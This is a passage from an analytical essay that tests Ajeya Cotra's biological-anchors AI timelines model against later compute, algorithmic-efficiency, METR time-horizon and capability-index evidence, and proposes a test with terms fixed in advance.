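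A commenter on Alexander's article suggested a less technical explanation, that social pressure may have pushed Cotra towards a respectable date. The commenter thought that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result near 2050. The commenter also noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as the opinions of people around her, and that she attributed it largely to further thought and conversations.

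Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom on algorithmic progress because only one relevant study existed. That overlooks Grace's work, though Grace's results wouldn't have supported threefold growth either. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision changed several other inputs, so she had other ways to get an earlier date. The revision shows that the model was flexible, but not that she used the flexibility to reach an acceptable answer.

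In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky makes a related accusation against Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy. He argues that it reached its timelines by invalid reasoning and promoted them over better ones while those timelines influenced its funding. Karnofsky's reading of the model as a soft upper bound is a partial defence, because an earlier arrival would not contradict such a bound. But Cotra and Karnofsky both used the model to inform their own medians, about 2050 for Cotra and about 2060 for Karnofsky.

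### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Alexander wrote that by February 2026, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has since moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

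Cotra's median of 2052 is about a quarter of a century later, but it is for a different milestone, the year when a developer could afford the compute for a model that would make economic growth about ten times faster. AI that outperforms experts might still need years to have that effect, because companies would have to adopt it and build factories, robots and other equipment. Even so, in her model, the chance that a developer could afford the compute by 2030 was only about 8%.

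The new forecast also depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, which Cotra's model left out. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has made progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They then extend recent trends in several ways. One method extrapolates how much AI increases the productivity of research staff and gives a date of mid-2028. Another uses only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate and gives a median of February 2027.

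Their forecast dates have moved quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change. Three months later, METR's report led to a much larger change.

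Other recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain unconvinced.

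It is not yet clear that the AI Futures Project's own model should replace Cotra's. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for this miss, including wrong parameters and missing parts of the model, but could not tell which was right.

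## Whether the brain-based compute requirements fit what models can do

Whether Cotra's compute requirements are right depends on what models can do at a given level of effective compute, so accurate growth rates wouldn't confirm them.

The anchors imply little about models below their compute requirements. For each anchor, Cotra estimated the compute at which a suitably trained model would be transformative, but not what a model with a thousandth of that compute could do.

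### Current models on the anchor scale

GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares two growth rates for effective compute. Starting from GPT-3, six years of growth at 3.6-fold a year gives about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a fourteenth of the lifetime anchor's median and below every other anchor's median. Growth at 10.7-fold a year gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 50 times the lifetime median, a twentieth of the short-horizon median, and thousands of times smaller than the other medians.

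The lower result is close to the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of physical compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, so using it amounts to assuming that methods haven't improved since 2020. The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra's physical compute and applies different yearly efficiency gains over the 6.3 years since GPT-3.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Effective compute of GPT-6 Astra (FLOP) | Anchor medians passed |
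|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3- to 1.4-fold | Cotra's assumption | 4–8 × 10²⁷ | none |
| 1.6-fold | Experiments with pretraining methods and data | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | lifetime |
| 1.8-fold | Language-model record, without the widening gap between transformers and LSTMs | 4 × 10²⁸ | lifetime |
| 3-fold | Language-model record, 2012–2023 | 10³⁰ | lifetime |
| 6-fold | Capability scale | 8 × 10³¹ | lifetime, short horizon |
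| 10-fold | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 2 × 10³³ | lifetime, short horizon |

Part of this spread comes from the choice of reference method. Cotra's requirements assume 2020 algorithms, and GPT-3 was already a transformer, so only improvements on the transformers of 2020 should count. If much of the threefold rate reflects transformers' growing lead over LSTMs, the 1.8-fold rate is the better choice, and it puts GPT-6 Astra 25 times lower on the scale. Using 2026 as the reference year would lower GPT-6 Astra to its physical compute, but the requirements would then have to fall by the same factor.

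On most of these estimates, the lifetime anchor was too low, since models have passed its median and the economy isn't growing ten times faster. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% weight. At the two highest rates, the short-horizon anchor also looks too low, unless her limit on algorithmic progress holds. She capped the gain for that anchor at a hundredfold, which would keep GPT-6 Astra below 10²⁹ FLOP.

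### Parameters and synapses

Current models are much smaller than the network Cotra described. She derived a size of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters for a transformative model, and the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. That parameter count is about 100 times Kimi K3's total of 2.8 trillion and about 2,900 times its active parameters. It is about 60 times Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5, and still 30 times the rumoured 10 trillion for GPT-6.

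Parameters and synapses aren't directly comparable. A parameter is a stored number that a network uses in simple arithmetic, while a synapse is a physical connection whose behaviour may take more than one number to describe. Researchers haven't agreed on how to convert one into the other.

Cotra's parameter count isn't directly comparable either, because she calculated it from the brain's computing speed using about 30 FLOP per subjective second for each parameter, a ratio that suits dense networks. A subjective second covers nearly five tokens, and each token takes two FLOP per active parameter, so Kimi K3 runs at about 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, or a third of a FLOP per total parameter. By Cotra's ratio, a model running at that speed would have only 30 billion parameters, a hundredth of Kimi K3's size.

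Comparing speeds avoids this problem. Kimi K3 does about a thousandth as much computation per subjective second as Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and a ten-thousandth as much as she expected of a transformative model. If the model writes ten hidden tokens of reasoning for every visible one, it does about 11 times as much computation per visible word. Its total is then roughly 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, the low end of her range for the brain. Whether to count the hidden tokens is debatable, because people also think before they speak.

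A developer can reach 10³¹ effective FLOP by training a fairly small network on a huge amount of data, but the short-horizon anchor describes a network with hundreds of trillions of parameters. If the small network isn't transformative, a defender of the anchor can reply that nobody has trained the model it describes.

### What METR's results imply about horizon length

Alexander argues that METR's measurements narrow the plausible horizon lengths. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are working through tasks that take hours, so he considers the shortest-horizon anchor ruled out. He also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely, because most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. He reasons that if the average employee leaves an AI company within a year, a chain of people with shorter horizons must be able to do valuable work.

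Models have since improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the time horizon, or the length of tasks that models can complete, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

But METR's time horizon describes the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length describes training. Horizon length is the average amount of data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to it has helped or hurt. Epoch AI suggests that for a true-or-false question about a sentence, this might be the length of the sentence. METR cites Cotra's report as earlier work on a similar idea, which may have encouraged people to treat the two as the same.

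A model could learn to do week-long tasks from training with very quick feedback. In pretraining, feedback comes after every token, or about five times per subjective second, which is faster than anything in Cotra's short range. If such training were enough to produce long time horizons, METR's results would support the short-horizon anchor, though Alexander draws the opposite conclusion.

The short-horizon anchor implies that a brain-sized model trained with quick feedback would be transformative, and its median estimate for training one is about 10³¹ FLOP. It doesn't imply that any model able to do tasks lasting seconds would be transformative. Assuming efficiency has tripled each year, GPT-6 Astra is still a factor of ten short of that median, so the lack of transformative AI doesn't yet rule out the anchor.

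Reinforcement learning is one reason it is hard to say what horizon length current training has, because it often scores an attempt only when the attempt ends. Cotra's medium-horizon range begins at 1,000 subjective seconds, or about 4,700 tokens, and a reasoning model can write more than that on one hard problem. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes METR's suggestion that this kind of training could explain why the time horizon has grown faster since 2024. Some of the recent gains may therefore have come from medium-horizon training.

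The other complication is that even next-token prediction can have a long effective horizon, because Cotra's definition accounts for noisy feedback and rare but important situations. If only a few passages in a million show someone carrying out a long plan, a model may have to train on an enormous amount of text before its average error shows whether it has improved at planning.

Models do seem to improve later on work with slow or vague feedback than on other work, as one would expect if horizon length matters. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Improvement that fast is some evidence that evaluation design doesn't require training with years-long feedback.

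Alexander's point about dividing up projects doesn't address Cotra's main argument for long horizons, which was about how long evolution took to shape people's ability to learn. An employee who stays for only six months still arrives with that ability. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point when it explains why people handle long tasks better than models do.

Progress in METR's time horizons can't be converted directly into progress in Cotra's horizon lengths, even for software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But in Cotra's formula, every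 tenfold increase in horizon length requires ten times the compute.

In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) also reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Alexander adds that the choice of horizon matters little in a forecast that covers about twelve orders of magnitude. But the short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take six years to grow that much at 15-fold a year, and 17 to 20 years at the rates Cotra projected for the years after 2025, so a mistake about horizon length could shift her forecast date a great deal.

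### A lower requirement based on current automation

Davidson's model gives intermediate predictions that Cotra's lacks, because it links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate. His central estimates are that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase. He based the 10,000-fold figure on several considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. He originally estimated that full automation would require 10³⁶ effective FLOP, with 2022 as the reference year.

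Crox's 2025 update works backwards from existing models. Crox estimated that OpenAI's o1 had about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, these figures put full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, a little over five orders of magnitude above o1 and 1/5,000 of Davidson's original figure. The equivalent using 2020 methods is roughly 10³³ FLOP, which is between Cotra's medians for short and medium horizons.

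The evidence for 2.5% is indirect. In METR's tests, models from mid-2024 performed about as well as a skilled researcher working for 30 minutes. Later that year, models matched people who worked for about four hours on a set of machine-learning research problems. Neither result measures the share of a researcher's job that AI could take over, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. As a rough check, Crox thought researchers would probably pay at least $400 a month for AI tools, which is about 1% of a $500,000 salary.

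The table shows how the requirement changes with the assumed share and the size of the gap between 1% and full automation. The dates start from GPT-6 Astra, at about 1.6 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP by 2022 methods, and leave out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Share automated in late 2024 | Compute increase from 1% to 100% | Compute required (FLOP) | Date at 15-fold growth a year | Date at 5-fold growth a year |
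|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000-fold | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10% | 1 million-fold | 3 × 10³¹ | 2028 | 2029 |
| 2.5% | 1 million-fold | 2 × 10³² | 2029 | 2031 |
| 1% | 1 million-fold | 10³³ | 2029 | 2032 |
| 1% | 100 million-fold | 10³⁵ | 2031 | 2035 |

If Davidson's gap stays the same, raising the assumed share from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement about 35-fold but moves the date by only one to two years. If the gap also varies, the requirement ranges over more than four orders of magnitude and the date over four to seven years. The size of the gap therefore matters at least as much as the 2.5% assumption and is no better established.

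At GPT-6 Astra's effective compute, Davidson's original model implies that AI can automate less than 1% of AI research tasks, while Crox's version of it implies nearly 30%. METR's finding that AI help explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the lower figure. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised, and that full automation of it is closer than he thought.

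This comparison also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If methods have improved tenfold a year since 2022, GPT-6 Astra has about 5 × 10³¹ effective FLOP, and Davidson's original curve gives about 12%. A defender of the original requirement could therefore explain the evidence by assuming faster algorithmic progress.

### A test with its terms fixed in advance

To prevent such adjustments, forecasters would have to agree on the reference method, the capability measure and the threshold before seeing the results. The reference method could be a 2020 transformer trained on the kind of text GPT-3 used. Researchers would train it and a current design at several scales, then compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. That would keep the efficiency estimate separate from the capability scores it is used to predict. They would still have to extrapolate to the largest models,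 because nobody is likely to use 10²⁷ FLOP on a six-year-old method.

A fixed version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could measure capability. The average slope for the Llama families implies a gain of about 9 ECI points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The table applies this slope to three growth rates over two years, with ranges based on the lowest and highest slopes that Ho and colleagues considered.

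| Growth in effective compute over two years | Predicted gain in ECI points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 5- to 7-fold (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 6–8 | 5–10 |
| 25-fold (recent growth in compute, with efficiency tripling yearly) | 13 | 9–17 |
| 225-fold (average growth since 2020) | 22 | 16–29 |

The highest score in November 2026 was 174. If progress follows Cotra's projected path, the highest score in November 2028 will be between 179 and 184. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, it would be 202, which is ahead of that path.

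The highest score rose by 24 points between August 2025 and November 2026. By the same calculation, Cotra's growth rates would have produced a rise of about six. Progress on this measure is well ahead of her path, although nobody set the terms of the comparison in advance.

A high score alone wouldn't show why progress was ahead of the forecast. If effective compute had grown 225-fold, a gain of 28 points would be within the predicted range, and Cotra's error would be in the growth rates. If effective compute had grown only 25-fold, the same gain would mean that each increase in compute had raised the score more than expected. Better post-training would be a likely reason, because a comparison based on loss misses most of its benefit.

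METR's time horizon could supply a threshold. In 2025 METR proposed one month of work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model will cross that threshold in spring 2027. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would make the crossing about four months earlier or later.

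Forecasters disagree widely about the right threshold for time horizons. One expert consulted by the AI Futures Project thought AI would need an average time horizon of about six weeks to match human coders, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. GPT-6 Astra is already above the low end of that interval. METR warns that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year time horizon might be able to do a three-year project on its own, or it might need regular feedback from a manager.

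The test should therefore include a second threshold based on ordinary work, such as the employee standard that all six models failed in Hong's tests. Otherwise, whoever reports the result could choose the more convenient measure afterwards. That choice could matter, because the time horizons Naam compared differed by a factor of more than 30.

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 shows the benefit of committing to numbers. Her later review gives 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours, which puts a work week at the top of that range. METR had enlarged its task set by November, so the comparison is approximate, but the direction of her error is clear.

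### Why the model is hard to refute

Even a well-designed test of this kind would only partly test the biological-anchors model. Cotra estimated how much compute transformative AI would need but not how capability would grow before then, so the slope in ECI points comes from Llama models. If scores rise faster than that slope predicts, the anchors could still be right about transformative AI.

Cotra's one estimate for a smaller ability, mastering an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, is hard to compare with what models can do. GPT-4 had roughly the required training compute in 2023, and two years later the AI Futures Project described Claude spending hours on parts of a Pokémon game that a person could finish in minutes. Claude's difficulties don't refute the estimate, because it was for a model trained specifically to learn new games, with feedback after about an hour of play.

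The range of anchors also makes the forecasting model hard to disprove. Suppose a suitably trained AI model reached 10³¹ effective FLOP and the economy did not change as a result. That would eliminate nearly all of the lifetime anchor's probability and half of the short-horizon anchor's, together about 12–15% of the total weight. The other anchors' share of the remaining probability would increase.

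Kokotajlo has praised the framework because it can accommodate so many views. For example, if someone thinks data will limit progress more than compute will, they can enter a higher compute requirement and keep the rest of the model. This flexibility makes the framework useful for comparing opinions, but it also means evidence can refute a particular set of inputs without refuting the framework.

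The date when transformative AI arrives is also an uneven test of Cotra's inputs. If the model is a best guess and not an upper bound, arrival by 2030 would be strong evidence against those inputs. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, that would be weak evidence for them, because many forecasts based on quite different reasoning also predict a later date.
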